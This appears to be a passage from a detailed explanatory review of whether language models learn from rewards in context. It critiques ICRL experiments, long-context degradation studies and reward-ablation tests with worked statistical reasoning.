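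The Game of 24 is a good example of what the rewards can tell the model. The player has to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, writes a solution in three steps, and in a separate call GPT-4.1 also judges whether 24 is still reachable from the numbers left. It gives 3 for "sure", 1 for "likely" and 0 for "impossible". The paper's appendix includes this attempt at 4, 9, 10 and 13:

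| Step | Numbers left | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | 3 |
| 19 − 13 = 6 | 4, 6 | 3 |
| 6 + 4 = 10 | 10 | 0 |

The rewards show that the first two steps are right and the third is wrong. Multiplying instead of adding in the third step gives 6 × 4 = 24. An agent that learns from reward would keep the first two steps and change the third, while an agent that copies attempts regardless of their reward would fail again.

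### The duck test

The group's argument rests on several signs together. They call it a duck test, after the saying that if something looks, swims and quacks like a duck, it probably is one. Their signs are that the model

- increases its reward,
- trades off exploration against exploitation,
- improves as the context grows,
- does worse when the context is cut short, and
- does worse when the reward is missing.

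We would expect all of these signs from a reinforcement learning algorithm, but some of them do little to rule out other explanations. Models also improve with more context when they read an expert's demonstrations and never see a reward. In the Preset version, the program decides when to explore, so the alternation mainly shows that the model follows instructions. The Autonomous version is better evidence of a trade-off, because the model makes the choice. The drop without reward is the most useful sign, because we wouldn't expect it from repeated sampling or plain copying.

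Song and colleagues also argue that a model learning from demonstrations cannot exceed their quality, so a model that surpasses its own earlier attempts must be doing something else. That would be true of a pure imitator, but a language model has other knowledge to draw on, and an independent sample will sometimes beat all previous ones by luck.

### Who gives the score

| Task | Model making the attempts | Source of the reward | Final measure |
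| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game of 24 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1, after each step | Whether the answer really makes 24 |
| Creative writing | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1, for coherence, from 1 to 10 | A language model's choice between two texts |
| ScienceWorld | GPT-4.1 mini | The simulated environment, for subgoals | The same points |
| Competition maths | Several open models | A separate grading model | Whether the answer is correct |
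| Unseen abstracts | GPT-4.1 mini | Overlap with the real abstract | The same overlap |

In the first two tasks the model grades its own work, so no outside information enters the context. The group still expected this to work because judging an answer is widely thought to be easier than producing one, but expected the model's best performance to be lower than with an external reward.

The main comparisons are with Best-of-N and two methods that use written feedback. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its own answer and revises it. In Reflexion, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and later prompts contain its recent reflections instead of the attempts and their rewards.

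In the Game of 24, the Preset version of ICRL solved 90% of the problems within 50 attempts and the Autonomous version solved 84%. Best-of-N reached 49%, Self-Refine 47% and Reflexion 44%. Best-of-N had an advantage, because the researchers used the true answer to pick its best attempt, while the ICRL versions had only GPT-4.1's own judgements.

In the creative writing task, the model had to write four paragraphs, each ending with a given sentence. On 100 such problems, a judge that corrects for length preferred the group's method to Reflexion 59% of the time, to a single text from a long-reasoning prompt 78%, to Self-Refine 86% and to Best-of-N 94%. These comparisons used the method's fiftieth text regardless of its score, so they don't depend on the running maximum.

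The 94% is odd because Best-of-N submitted the highest-scoring of 50 texts but did worse against the method than a single text from the long-reasoning prompt. If the coherence score were a good guide to what the final judge liked, picking the top text of 50 should have helped a lot. One likely reason it didn't is that a scale of ten whole numbers leaves many texts tied for first place. The scorer also compared every text with the same short passage about a quiet dawn, which is unrelated to the four given sentences. A weak reward makes it harder to attribute the method's success to the reward, since reading 49 of its own drafts might also help a model write better.

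ScienceWorld is a text-based game with 30 school-science tasks, such as changing the state of water. The best return over all attempts averaged 88 out of 100 for Preset and 87 for Autonomous, against 83 for Self-Refine, 75 for Best-of-N and 74 for Reflexion. Attempts with a long record cost more, so the group also compared the methods by dollar cost, and its own methods still did better.

Besides the reward, the feedback in this game's record includes the environment's reply to each action and a note on whether the attempt succeeded. In one example from the appendix, the model goes to the bathroom (3 points), focuses on the water in the toilet (66) and later turns on the stove in the kitchen (2), for a total of 71. On its next attempt, it repeats the first two actions but tries to turn on the stove before it has gone to the kitchen. The game rejects the command, and the total is 69. The model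 may have repeated the opening because it earned 69 points, or because it was in the prompt. The next attempt could also improve even if the record showed no points, because the model could infer from the rejected command that it was in the wrong room.

### Solved at least once

The 90% for the Game of 24 is a running maximum, which counts a problem as solved if any of the 50 attempts succeeded. Best-of-N is scored the same way, so the scoring does not explain the 41-point gap. The gap is also larger than luck would explain. A single ordinary attempt at step-by-step reasoning succeeded 6% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, 50 independent attempts would solve 1 − 0.94⁵⁰ = 95% of them. Best-of-N solved only 49%, so independent attempts must keep failing on the same problems, many of which the loop solved.

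The running maximum doesn't show whether the model keeps solving a problem after first solving it. Preset's curve for the current attempt rises and falls, which the group attributes to the alternating instructions. Someone who took only the last answer could therefore do worse than 90%. This hardly matters in the Game of 24, where anyone can check the arithmetic, but it would matter for a task where the user cannot tell which of 50 answers is right.

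The running maximum can also make a method look less impressive. In ScienceWorld, the group puts its method's lead over the baselines at about 20% when scoring the current attempt, after enough attempts. The method's lead over Self-Refine is five points when scoring the running maximum. As in the box game, the methods' best scores are closer together than their latest ones.

On competition maths, the group compared its method with Reflexion and Self-Refine but not with Best-of-N, the most needed comparison. It described the first two as the strongest baselines from the other tasks, although Best-of-N had beaten both in the Game of 24. Qwen3-32B solved 22.5% of the problems from AIME, an American school competition, without the loop and 46.7% with it. Some of this increase might come from having more chances, since each problem got many attempts. Scoring the same number of independent attempts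 with the same grader would show how much.

The maths results also depend on the model. Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on reached 80.0% on AIME with the loop and 83.3% with Self-Refine. On the harder HMMT competition, it reached 60.0% with both the loop and Reflexion. Phi-4, a smaller model, did no better with the loop than with Reflexion on either competition. The main text says that the method consistently beats both baselines "in all settings", but the appendix says "almost all cases", which fits these figures better.

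### What the instructions and the rewards contribute

To find out which parts of the loop matter, the group ran it with some of them changed:

| Condition | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Zero rewards | Every reward reads 0 |
| Short context | Only the last three attempts are in the prompt |
| Exploration only | The model always explores and sees no rewards |
| Exploitation only | The model always exploits and sees the rewards |
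| No instruction | The prompt says nothing about exploring or exploiting |

Exploitation-only did about as well as Preset and Autonomous, so telling the model to explore added little once it could see its rewards. Chance variation between samples may have supplied enough variety. The result weakens the exploration sign in the duck test.

The exploration-only condition did much worse, even when measured by the running maximum. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that the loop does more than produce many different attempts and keep the best. If that were all it did, a model that always tried something new should have caught up.

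However, this condition removes both the rewards and the instruction to exploit, and the exploration instruction can itself do harm. The model must take steps that differ from those of every previous attempt. Four different numbers form six pairs, and each pair allows six operations (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients), so there are only 36 possible first steps. A model that followed this instruction literally would run out after 36 of its 50 attempts. Before that, it would have to abandon a good first step whenever a later step went wrong. In the attempt at 4, 9, 10 and 13, it would give up 9 + 10 = 19 even though only the last step needed changing.

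Setting the rewards to zero is a cleaner test, because the usual instructions can stay. Performance fell, which counts in favour of the group's claim. But a zero is not the same as no information. In the Game of 24 it means that 24 is out of reach, so the altered record tells the model that even its correct steps were hopeless. The loss could come from missing information or from false information. Either way, the model must be reading the numbers, but only the first would show how much it gains from them. Deleting the rewards while keeping the instructions would separate the two. (When Kwon and colleagues later deleted them, the curve hardly changed.)

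The group also found that some attention heads inside the network responded to the rewards. They gave Qwen3-32B five of its earlier texts for each of 100 writing problems and randomly assigned each text a reward of 1 or 10. They measured how strongly each of 2,048 attention heads attended to each text, compared with a prompt in which every reward was 1. For 597 heads, or 29%, attention correlated significantly with the reward, when chance alone would produce about 102. Of these, 249 attended more to texts with a high reward and 348 to texts with a low one.

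Because the labels were random, the quality of the texts cannot explain the correlations. The correlations may be very weak, though. With 500 observations per head, even a correlation of 0.09 is statistically significant, and it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in attention. The experiment also measures only attention. Learning from reward would require the model's next text to improve when the labels are right, and the experiment does not test this.

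### How much the longer history contributes

Cutting the context to three attempts lowered performance, as the duck test requires. Preset alternates its instructions, so at least one of those three attempts is exploratory. A good early solution also soon drops out of the context unless the model repeats it.

A longer record might help for reasons unrelated to reward, however. In the Game of 24, the model can see in the record which answers it has already given, and avoiding repeats lets it cover more of the possibilities. The group tested a full record with rewards, a short record with rewards and a full record with zeros, but not a short record with zeros. If shortening the record hurt performance just as much when all the rewards were zero, the benefit of a longer record would have nothing to do with reward. If it hurt performance only when the rewards were real, that would be strong evidence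 for the group's interpretation.

They also gave Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, context windows of 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. On AIME, the loop solved 40.0%, 43.3% and 46.7% of the problems. The paper does not give the number of problems, but nearly all its AIME results for the loop and the two baselines are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30. The percentages then correspond to these counts:

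| Method | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICRL | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Self-Refine | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Reflexion | 9 | 9 | 10 |

Each step up is one more solved problem. Even if the longest window solved the same 12 problems as the shortest plus two more, a difference that large would occur by chance half the time, according to an exact paired test. Self-Refine, which relies on written criticism, gained three problems from the longer window, one more than the loop did. So the trend, if real, is not specific to learning from numerical rewards.

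The count of 30 is uncertain because Llama 4 Maverick scored 35% in another comparison, which would be 10.5 problems out of 30. Some results may combine two runs or cover 60 problems. With 60 problems, the loop's scores would be 24, 26 and 28, and the same test would still give a gap of four problems about one time in eight.

Treating window size as a measure of experience has another problem. For the maths tasks, the group shortened past answers so that at least 32 attempts would fit. That leaves about 250 tokens per attempt in the smallest window and 1,000 in the largest. The larger windows may therefore have held more of the reasoning from each attempt but no more attempts. Comparing 4, 8, 16 and 32 attempts, all cut to the same length, would measure the effect of more episodes directly.

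The loop's own creative-writing scores are uninformative. It scores exactly 50.00% at all three context lengths, and also with every model in a separate comparison, almost certainly because the judge compares every text with the loop's own. A text compared with itself wins half the time, however good it is. The baselines' scores contain a little information. Self-Refine's win rate falls from 46.3% in the smallest window to 44.4% in the largest, and Reflexion's falls from 42.7% to 40.7%. If each baseline was compared with the loop at the same window size, the loop's lead grew by about two points. That is within the standard errors of one to three and a half points in the GPT-4.1 comparisons, and the lead would also grow if longer contexts made the baselines worse.

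### Abstracts the model could not have read

The group designed one more task to separate learning from search. They took 30 papers that had appeared after GPT-4.1 mini's training data ended and gave the model only their titles. It had to reconstruct each paper's abstract, and after every attempt it received a ROUGE-recall score, which is roughly

recall = (words of the real abstract that also occur in the attempt) / (words in the real abstract)

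The best of 1,024 independent attempts had an average ROUGE score of 0.44, compared with 0.45 for Self-Refine and 0.46 for Reflexion. The loop kept improving after those methods had levelled off, and reached 0.59 over 200 rounds. Song and colleagues conclude that the model learned from the reward, because the real abstracts were not in its training data and it could not have found them by searching its memory.

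This is good evidence against unguided search, since Best-of-N had five times as many attempts and did far worse. But recall does not penalise extra words. Suppose the real abstract has 150 words and an attempt contains 66 of them, for a recall of 0.44. If the model adds 100 words and 23 of them match, recall rises to 89/150 = 0.59, even though the other 77 match nothing. The model could have raised its score mainly by writing longer abstracts. If it did so because longer attempts had earned more reward, it would still be learning from reward, but it would be learning to write more and learning little about the paper itself. The group does not report a length limit or a check on how long the attempts became.

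The improvement could also come from search guided by the score. A program could go through a dictionary, add one word at a time and keep each word that raised the score. It would eventually match every word in the abstract without understanding any of them. Comparing the loop with such a program would show how much the model's knowledge of language adds, but not that the model fails to learn from reward, because in the loop no outside program decides which words to keep. If the model itself compares the scores and keeps the words that helped, it is using the rewards of its own actions to choose better ones, and search becomes hard to distinguish from learning.

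Removing the rewards would be more informative here than in the Game of 24, because the model can check its own arithmetic but can't check its guesses against an abstract it has never seen. If recall still rose without the rewards, the likely causes would be longer attempts or better imitation of how abstracts usually sound.

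## Long histories that make models worse

A longer input can lower a language model's performance even when the added text is relevant or harmless. This effect, called long-context degradation, makes improvement curves harder to interpret when earlier episodes stay in the context. Each new episode adds length along with information, so a model may learn from every episode and still have a flat or falling curve.

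Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the past a model could see in four tasks from *VisGym*, a set of 17 tasks for vision-language models, which read images as well as text. In each turn, the model sees an image, chooses an action and gets a short text reply, for example that the action was invalid. An episode ends when the model stops, or after 20 or 30 turns. The group showed the model either the current turn only, the last two turns, the last four, or the whole episode so far.

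| Task | What the model has to do | What earlier turns can add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maze 2D | Find a way through a maze shown in full | Which moves hit a wall |
| Sliding Block | Slide blocks into a target arrangement | Which moves were illegal |
| Fetch Reach | Move a simulated robot arm to a target | How the arm responds to a command |
| Matchstick Rotation | Move and turn a matchstick onto a target | How far a command of a given size moves it |

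The group tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models, Qwen3-VL-235B and GLM-4.5V. Performance tended to improve with up to about four turns of history and fall with the full history. But GPT-5 kept benefiting from more history in Matchstick Rotation, as did Gemini in Maze 2D. In Sliding Block, Gemini got worse as its history grew.

Two of these exceptions make sense. In Matchstick Rotation, the scale of the moves is hidden, so the model can learn it only from earlier turns. In Sliding Block, the current image shows everything the model needs, but the same is true of Maze 2D, where Gemini benefited from a longer history. Some of these differences may be due to chance. The main evaluation used 70 episodes per task, and if this experiment did too, each success rate has a standard error of up to six percentage points.

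The drop with the full history may come partly from its length and partly from old mistakes, which the model might copy and which a four-turn window removes. In an episode of four turns or fewer, the four-turn prompt and the full history are identical, so the gap must come from longer episodes. Gemini's successful episodes usually took only three to five steps, so by the time the two prompts differ much, the model is often in trouble and its history contains many bad moves. Wang's group also found that models often repeat the same action.

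These are also turns within one episode, and the only reward comes at the end. The experiment therefore shows that a longer history can hurt performance, but it does not test whether a model learns from the rewards of earlier episodes.

### A gain and a cost

A simple formula shows how a model that learns can produce a curve that rises and then falls. Its score with n episodes in view is

S(n) = S₀ + G(n) − C(n)

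where S₀ is the score with an empty history, G(n) is the gain from information and C(n) is the cost of length.

In an invented example, a model starts at 30% and can gain at most 40 points. Each episode adds a fifth of the remaining gain, so the total gain after n episodes is G(n) = 40·(1 − 0.8ⁿ). The table combines this gain with each of two possible drops in performance. The steady drop is one point per episode. The early drop is 12·(1 − 0.3ⁿ), which approaches 12 points within a few episodes and then levels off.

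| Episodes in view | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from information | 0 | 8 | 14 | 24 | 36 | 40 | 40 |
| Score with the steady cost | 30% | 37% | 42% | 50% | 56% | 50% | 30% |
| Score with the early cost | 30% | 30% | 33% | 42% | 54% | 58% | 58% |

With the steady penalty, each episode's length lowers the score by one point. The information in the first episode raises the score by 8 points, the tenth by 1.07 and the eleventh by only 0.86, so the score peaks at ten episodes. After forty, the model has learned practically everything, but the length penalty has cancelled the gain and it scores no better than with an empty history.

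When the harm from a longer history comes early, the score has no peak. The model seems to learn nothing from the first episode because the gain and the harm cancel out. Its score then rises for a long time, so a test of one episode would miss the learning.

### How quickly the cost appears

Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, found a pattern closer to the early cost. They asked six models 198 difficult science questions, each with four possible answers, after up to 64,000 tokens of earlier conversation. In one condition, this conversation came from real users' chats and had nothing to do with the question. These are four of the models' accuracies, averaged over three runs:

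| Model | No earlier text | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 45.3% | 46.1% | 45.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 54.5% | 54.5% | 48.8% | 48.1% |
| Gemini Flash | 47.6% | 41.2% | 42.1% | 42.1% |
| Claude Haiku | 36.5% | 36.5% | 33.2% | 35.2% |

GPT-4o lost about seven points in the first 4,000 tokens and no more after that. The group suggests that a short conversation can change answers the model was unsure of, but even a long one doesn't change the answers it was confident in.

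In another condition, the earlier text consisted of questions and answers from subjects such as history and law, and the instructions appeared only once, at the top. Gemini Flash's accuracy fell to 12.8% at 64,000 tokens. Guessing would score 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Repeating the instructions just before the question raised accuracy to 43.8%, so most of the loss came from the instructions being too far from the question. The same could happen in a test of learning over episodes if the prompt states the task once and then adds fifty attempts below it. Repeating the task before each new attempt would be an easy precaution.

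A history can also be useful without becoming more useful as it grows. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models predict what users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, would do next, such as liking a video or buying a product. For 66 users with very long records, they varied the context window from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens and found no consistent gain from longer windows.

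The models did use the records. The group measured this with AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case where the user acted above one where the user didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Qwen3-235B scored 0.67 with the user's own history, 0.52 with no history and 0.49 with another user's history. A model may therefore still be using the user's history even if its curve is flat from 16,000 tokens on. Recent behaviour may already contain most of the useful information, or older behaviour may help about as much as the extra length hurts.

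Summaries and a search for relevant past events brought only modest gains. A shorter record should help a lot if length were the main problem, so this result favours the first explanation, although Chen's group thinks that these methods also lose important details. The models predicted other people's actions and received no rewards, so the experiment concerns the use of long histories, not reinforcement learning.

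### Longer inputs with the same content

In most of these experiments, the longer history also has different content. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) changed only the length in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems into the information needed and the question, then inserted up to about 30,000 tokens of padding between the two. The tasks were school maths, multiple-choice questions, programming, and adding three numbers from a list of fifty.

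To check whether the model could still find the information, the group also asked it to recite the problem word for word. With essays as padding, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, as many as without padding, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

Performance still dropped when the group replaced the essays with blank spaces. One problem gives x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and the model normally answers 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it wrote that x2 equals 100, then that it could not work out x3 because it did not have the value of x2.

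When Du's group put the spaces before the problem, so that the information and the question stayed together, Llama still lost up to 20% and Mistral-7B up to 17%, so the distance between the information and the question isn't the whole explanation. The group also blocked the models from attending to the padding, which left that distance as the only difference from the short prompt. Llama's accuracy on school maths still fell from 86.1% to 66.5% at 30,000 tokens, and Mistral's from 64.5% to 49.4%. Du's group links these losses to the positions in the context that a model has seen in training. The long-context transformer in Ma's interrupted bandit may have had a similar problem.

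Larger commercial models lost much less. With 30,000 spaces of padding, GPT-4o lost between zero and seven points on the four tasks. Gemini 2.0 lost up to four points on two tasks, stayed at 100% on the addition task and gained six points on school maths, so padding can also raise a score slightly without the model learning anything. However, a Claude model fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on the multiple-choice questions, which is again well below chance and suggests that the model had trouble giving an answer at all.

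Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) extends the evidence to 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models do better with less text, but it published its code. One test used 306 questions about a user's past chats. The models saw either the full chat history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All did better with the short version. Turning on reasoning mode improved scores with both versions, but scores with the short version were still higher.

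Some of this gap arises because Claude models often declined to answer when they had the full history, even though it contained the answer. In a test of learning, such a model might be able to identify the action that had earned the most reward but still decline to choose it.

Chroma also found that the type of extra text matters. In a separate test, models had to find the statement in a long document that answered a question. Other statements on the same topic that did not answer it lowered performance further, and their effect grew with length. Past attempts at a task are more like these statements than like blank spaces. A failed program may differ from a correct one by a single line, so a history full of failures could hurt a model more than the same amount of neutral text.

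### When dropping history hurts

Cutting the history does not always help. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test with puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The official test program deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the system summarise the history when it grew too long. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

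OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model does better with its own settings. It also changed both settings together, so we can't tell from the result how much each contributed. Keeping the reasoning gives the model more information, and summarising preserves older information in less space. According to the text, a fuller context window caused only a slight loss, and forgetting seems to have been the larger problem.

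This differs from VisGym because what a model learns early in these games can stay useful for a long time. In the formula, G(n) keeps rising. The model never sees its score, but it sees which level it has reached, so it can tell from reaching a new level that its earlier actions worked.

### Separating length from learning

The most direct control is to pad a short history with neutral text until it is as long as a long one. In the invented example with a steady loss from length, the model scores 50% with four episodes and 50% with twenty, which looks like a plateau. With four episodes padded to the length of twenty, it would score 30 + 24 − 20 = 34%. The extra length therefore lowers the score by 16 points, and learning from the sixteen additional episodes raises it by the same amount. If padding left the score at 50%, length would not explain the plateau, and one of the causes discussed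 for demonstrations would be more likely.

The size of the measured loss depends on the padding, however. On programming problems, Llama lost 19.4 points with 30,000 spaces but 50 points when the model could not attend to the padding. Neutral text may also do less harm than real failed attempts. And length may weaken the model's use of its history as well as its general performance, in which case the net effect is not simply the gain from the history minus the loss from length.

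A second control keeps the number of tokens fixed while the number of episodes varies. The experimenter starts with a prompt full of neutral text and replaces the text with episodes one by one. If the prompt is always as long as twenty episodes, the model in the example scores 10% with no episodes, 34% with four, 46% with ten and 50% with twenty. The peak at ten disappears because the length no longer changes. If a peak remained, length could not be the cause, and the later episodes would probably be lowering the score.

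A rising curve in this test would show that episodes help more than neutral text, but not that the model uses their rewards. Shortening each episode to fit more into the same space is simpler, but it removes detail. A model might then do worse with more episodes because each has lost the step that mattered.

Experimenters can also ask the model to recall a past reward, such as the one from episode 7. If it can do this with a short history but not with a long one, its curve may flatten because it can no longer find the rewards. A correct answer is less informative, since Llama could recite problems perfectly and still fail to solve them. The experimenter also tells the model which episode to look for, whereas a model choosing its next action has to work out which episodes matter. Recalling one reward is also much easier than comparing averages computed from forty.

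The last control compares the full history with a compact record. *State Design Matters* (2026) reports that a summary can improve decisions in long tasks by removing noise. *LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the growing history with a fixed set of learned vectors. In ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, this system succeeded 92.5% of the time within 30 actions, compared with 62.5% for the same base model, Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to read the full history. The system's training also included information about the game's hidden state, so the shorter input may account for only part of the gain.

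Compact records can also be much worse. In the same comparison, three other agents that kept their memory as text succeeded 86.5%, 30.5% and 6.0% of the time. A poor result with a compact record may therefore mean that the record left out something important, and it does not rule out that long histories can make models worse.

Du's group tested a compact record that changes the wording as little as possible. The model first recites the relevant information from the long input, then solves the problem in a new, short prompt. With 26,250 tokens of padding, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%. Reciting also raised accuracy without padding, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so about 26 of the 31 points gained with padding seem to come from shortening the input.

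A summary of past episodes differs from the full history in format as well as length, and the bandit experiments showed that format alone can matter. To separate the two effects, experimenters could pad the summary to the length of the full history. If the padded summary did as well as the short one, the summary's advantage over the full history would come from its format or the selection of information. If the padded summary did no better than the full history, length would be the likely cause.

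## Swapping the rewards: a curve that rises almost unchanged

Padding a history shows how its length affects an improvement curve, while reward ablation shows whether the curve depends on the rewards. Kwon and colleagues, at the Korean institute KAIST, devoted a paper to reward ablation. They studied the simplest kind of history, in which the prompt contains raw attempts and their rewards, without any program filtering or summarising them.

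### Four versions of the rewards

Two of the benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, are sets of short programming problems, and the reward is the share of automatic tests that a program passes. The third is ScienceWorld, the text-based game that Song's group also used. Kwon's group took 40 tasks from each benchmark and ran every condition three times with the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B. A run lasted 50 episodes on the programming problems and 10 in ScienceWorld.

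| Condition | What the prompt shows beside each attempt |
| --- | --- |
| True | The reward the attempt earned |
| Reversed | The highest possible reward minus the true one, plus the lowest, so 80% of tests passed reads as 20% |
| Random | A number drawn from the rewards that occur in the experiment |
| None | The attempt alone |

All four conditions beat the baseline, which was the same model without any history, on every benchmark, and their curves lay close together. On the programming problems, the model did slightly worse with reversed rewards than with true ones, but stayed well above the baseline. In the box game, by contrast, an agent that learns from reversed rewards never finds the prize after the first episode.

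The group compared the final scores task by task. Here are the average differences in points, with 95% intervals:

| Benchmark | True minus random | True minus none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval+ | +0.5 (−6.4 to +7.5) | +3.7 (−5.6 to +13.0) |
| MBPP+ | +2.8 (−4.2 to +9.8) | +1.4 (−6.4 to +9.1) |
| ScienceWorld | −0.8 (−9.4 to +7.9) | +2.0 (−6.7 to +10.6) |

Every interval includes zero, so the experiment found no significant benefit from true rewards. But it could easily have missed a moderate one: true rewards might add as much as 13 points on HumanEval+. Kwon's group acknowledges that small effects remain possible, but maintains that even the upper ends of the intervals are a small fraction of the gain over the baseline. That seems doubtful for MBPP+. The model averaged about 25% in a separate test on this benchmark. If its scores here were similar, the upper end of 9.8 points would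 be a large part of any gain. Narrowing the first MBPP+ interval to three points either side would require about 220 tasks instead of 40. The group also gives no interval for true against reversed rewards, the comparison that should show the largest gap if the model learns from reward.

### Fourteen out of 360

As a history grows, the four conditions soon differ in more than their rewards, because each accumulates its own attempts. The group therefore ran a second test with fixed histories. For each problem, they sampled five attempts without any context and showed the same five in every condition, changing only the rewards. Six models each tried 30 problems from each programming benchmark, giving 360 model-problem pairs. Each score averages five new attempts per history over three repetitions.

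The group sorted the pairs into three categories:

- **No improvement:** true rewards scored below the baseline (213 pairs).
- **Reward-agnostic:** true rewards beat the baseline, but random or reversed rewards did at least as well (133 pairs).
- **Reward-sensitive:** true rewards beat the baseline and both altered versions (14 pairs).

Only 3.9% of the pairs are reward-sensitive, which sounds decisive. But the categories handle ties and small differences badly, as four invented problems show.

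| Baseline | True | Random | Reversed | Category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Reward-agnostic |
| 80% | 95% | 96% | 40% | Reward-agnostic |
| 80% | 95% | 94% | 94% | Reward-sensitive |
| 100% | 100% | 90% | 50% | None of the three |

On the first problem, the model reaches the ceiling in every condition, so the result cannot show whether it used the rewards. On the second, reversing the rewards ruins its performance, yet the problem counts as reward-agnostic because random rewards scored one point higher than true ones. The third counts as reward-sensitive because of a one-point difference. The fourth fits no category because true rewards scored the same as the baseline. The published counts add up to 360, so they must include such ties, most likely under "no improvement".

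Ties were probably very common. If the rewards had no effect and there were no ties, the true rewards would still score highest of the three versions at least a third of the time, by luck. At least 49 of the 147 improved pairs would then count as reward-sensitive, but the group found 14. For luck alone to produce so few, at most 29% of the improved pairs could have had a single highest score. The low count is therefore stronger evidence about ties than about the models' use of reward.

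Some histories also gave the models no basis for preferring one attempt over another, because every attempt received the same reward. If a model either passes or fails a problem and succeeds 10% of the time, five independent attempts all have the same outcome with probability 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵ = 59%. The same is true if it succeeds 90% of the time. Reversing identical rewards leaves them identical. Partial scores make this rarer, but a fair test would count only the problems whose histories contain both better and worse attempts.

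These histories may not have helped most of the models. A history with no effect would beat the baseline in about half of all comparisons without ties, and these histories beat it in 41% of all pairs. The three open models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, improved in 39 of 180 pairs. The three commercial models (GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) improved in 108 of 180, so these models provide most of the evidence about what causes improvement.

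When the group applied the same categories to the runs with growing histories, about half of the improvement on MBPP+ was reward-sensitive. The group emphasises the other half, but half is far more than 14 in 147. A small preference for better attempts can build up over a longer run, which may also produce fewer ties. The near-identical average curves are therefore much better evidence for the group's thesis than the count of 14.

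### Which attempts the model repeats

Scores can hide what a model does with its history, so Kwon's group also measured how often Qwen3.5-9B wrote the same program again. They showed it ten fixed attempts at each problem and tracked the best and the worst. The first measure is a leave-one-out difference,

Δ(τ) = log π(τ | q, m, M) − log π(τ | q, m, M without τ)

where τ is an attempt, q is the problem, m is the instruction and M is the set of ten attempts. The formula compares the probability of writing τ when the prompt contains it with the probability when only the other nine attempts are there. The group averaged the logarithms over the tokens of the program.

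Without any rewards, Δ was 0.416 for the worst attempt and 0.162 for the best. Since e^0.416 = 1.52, showing the worst attempt made each of its tokens about one and a half times as likely on average. Adding the true rewards lowered the worst attempt's Δ to 0.360 and raised the best attempt's to 0.173. When the group reversed only the tracked attempt's reward, the worst attempt's Δ rose to 0.474 and the best attempt's fell to 0.145. The rewards therefore do affect the model's predictions, in the direction we would expect from reinforcement learning.

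The group describes this response as small because no reward moved Δ by more than 0.058 from its value without rewards, which is 14% of the 0.416 effect of showing the worst attempt. But for that attempt, the value without rewards lies about midway between the values with the true and reversed rewards. Switching from the true reward to the reversed one moved its Δ by 0.114, which is 27% of the effect of showing the attempt, though still much smaller than that effect.

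The second measure is easier to interpret. The group generated 500 programs per condition and counted how many had the same structure as an attempt in the history, ignoring differences such as layout.

| Prompt | Repeats the best attempt | Repeats the worst | Repeats any of the ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem only | 1.1% | 0.7% | 16.3% |
| Attempts without rewards | 1.8% | 3.1% | 34.3% |
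| True rewards | 3.0% | 2.5% | 30.5% |
| All rewards reversed | 1.1% | 3.1% | 29.4% |
| Random rewards | 1.0% | 3.6% | 30.7% |
| All rewards zero | 1.7% | 2.3% | 27.3% |
| True rewards, tracked attempt last | 13.2% | 3.2% | 41.9% |
| True rewards, five extra copies of it | 22.8% | 3.5% | 45.4% |

(In the last two rows, the group moved or copied the best attempt in one run and the worst in another. The last column comes from the runs that tracked the best.)

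The model repeats 16.3% of these programs without seeing them, because it wrote them originally. Showing them doubles the rate. Marking every attempt as a complete failure hardly reduces it, and an instruction not to imitate repeated failures leaves it at about 30%. This is strong evidence of copying, because the model kept reproducing programs that the prompt marked as failures. If it just didn't need the rewards, it could have ignored them and written something new.

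Reward had a larger effect on how often the model produced the best attempt. Showing that attempt without a reward raised the rate by 0.7 points, from 1.1% to 1.8%, and adding its true reward raised it by another 1.2 points, so by this measure the reward mattered more than showing the attempt. With random or reversed rewards, the model repeated the best attempt about a third as often as with true ones.

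These rates are low enough for chance to matter. When only the best attempt's reward is wrong, the paper reports a rate of 1.6% in the main text and 2.4% in the appendix. When the best attempt is placed last, it reports 13.2% and 14.9%. The first discrepancy, 0.8 points, is about as large as several of the reward effects. A low replay rate is also compatible with learning, because a model can write a different program that passes the same tests.

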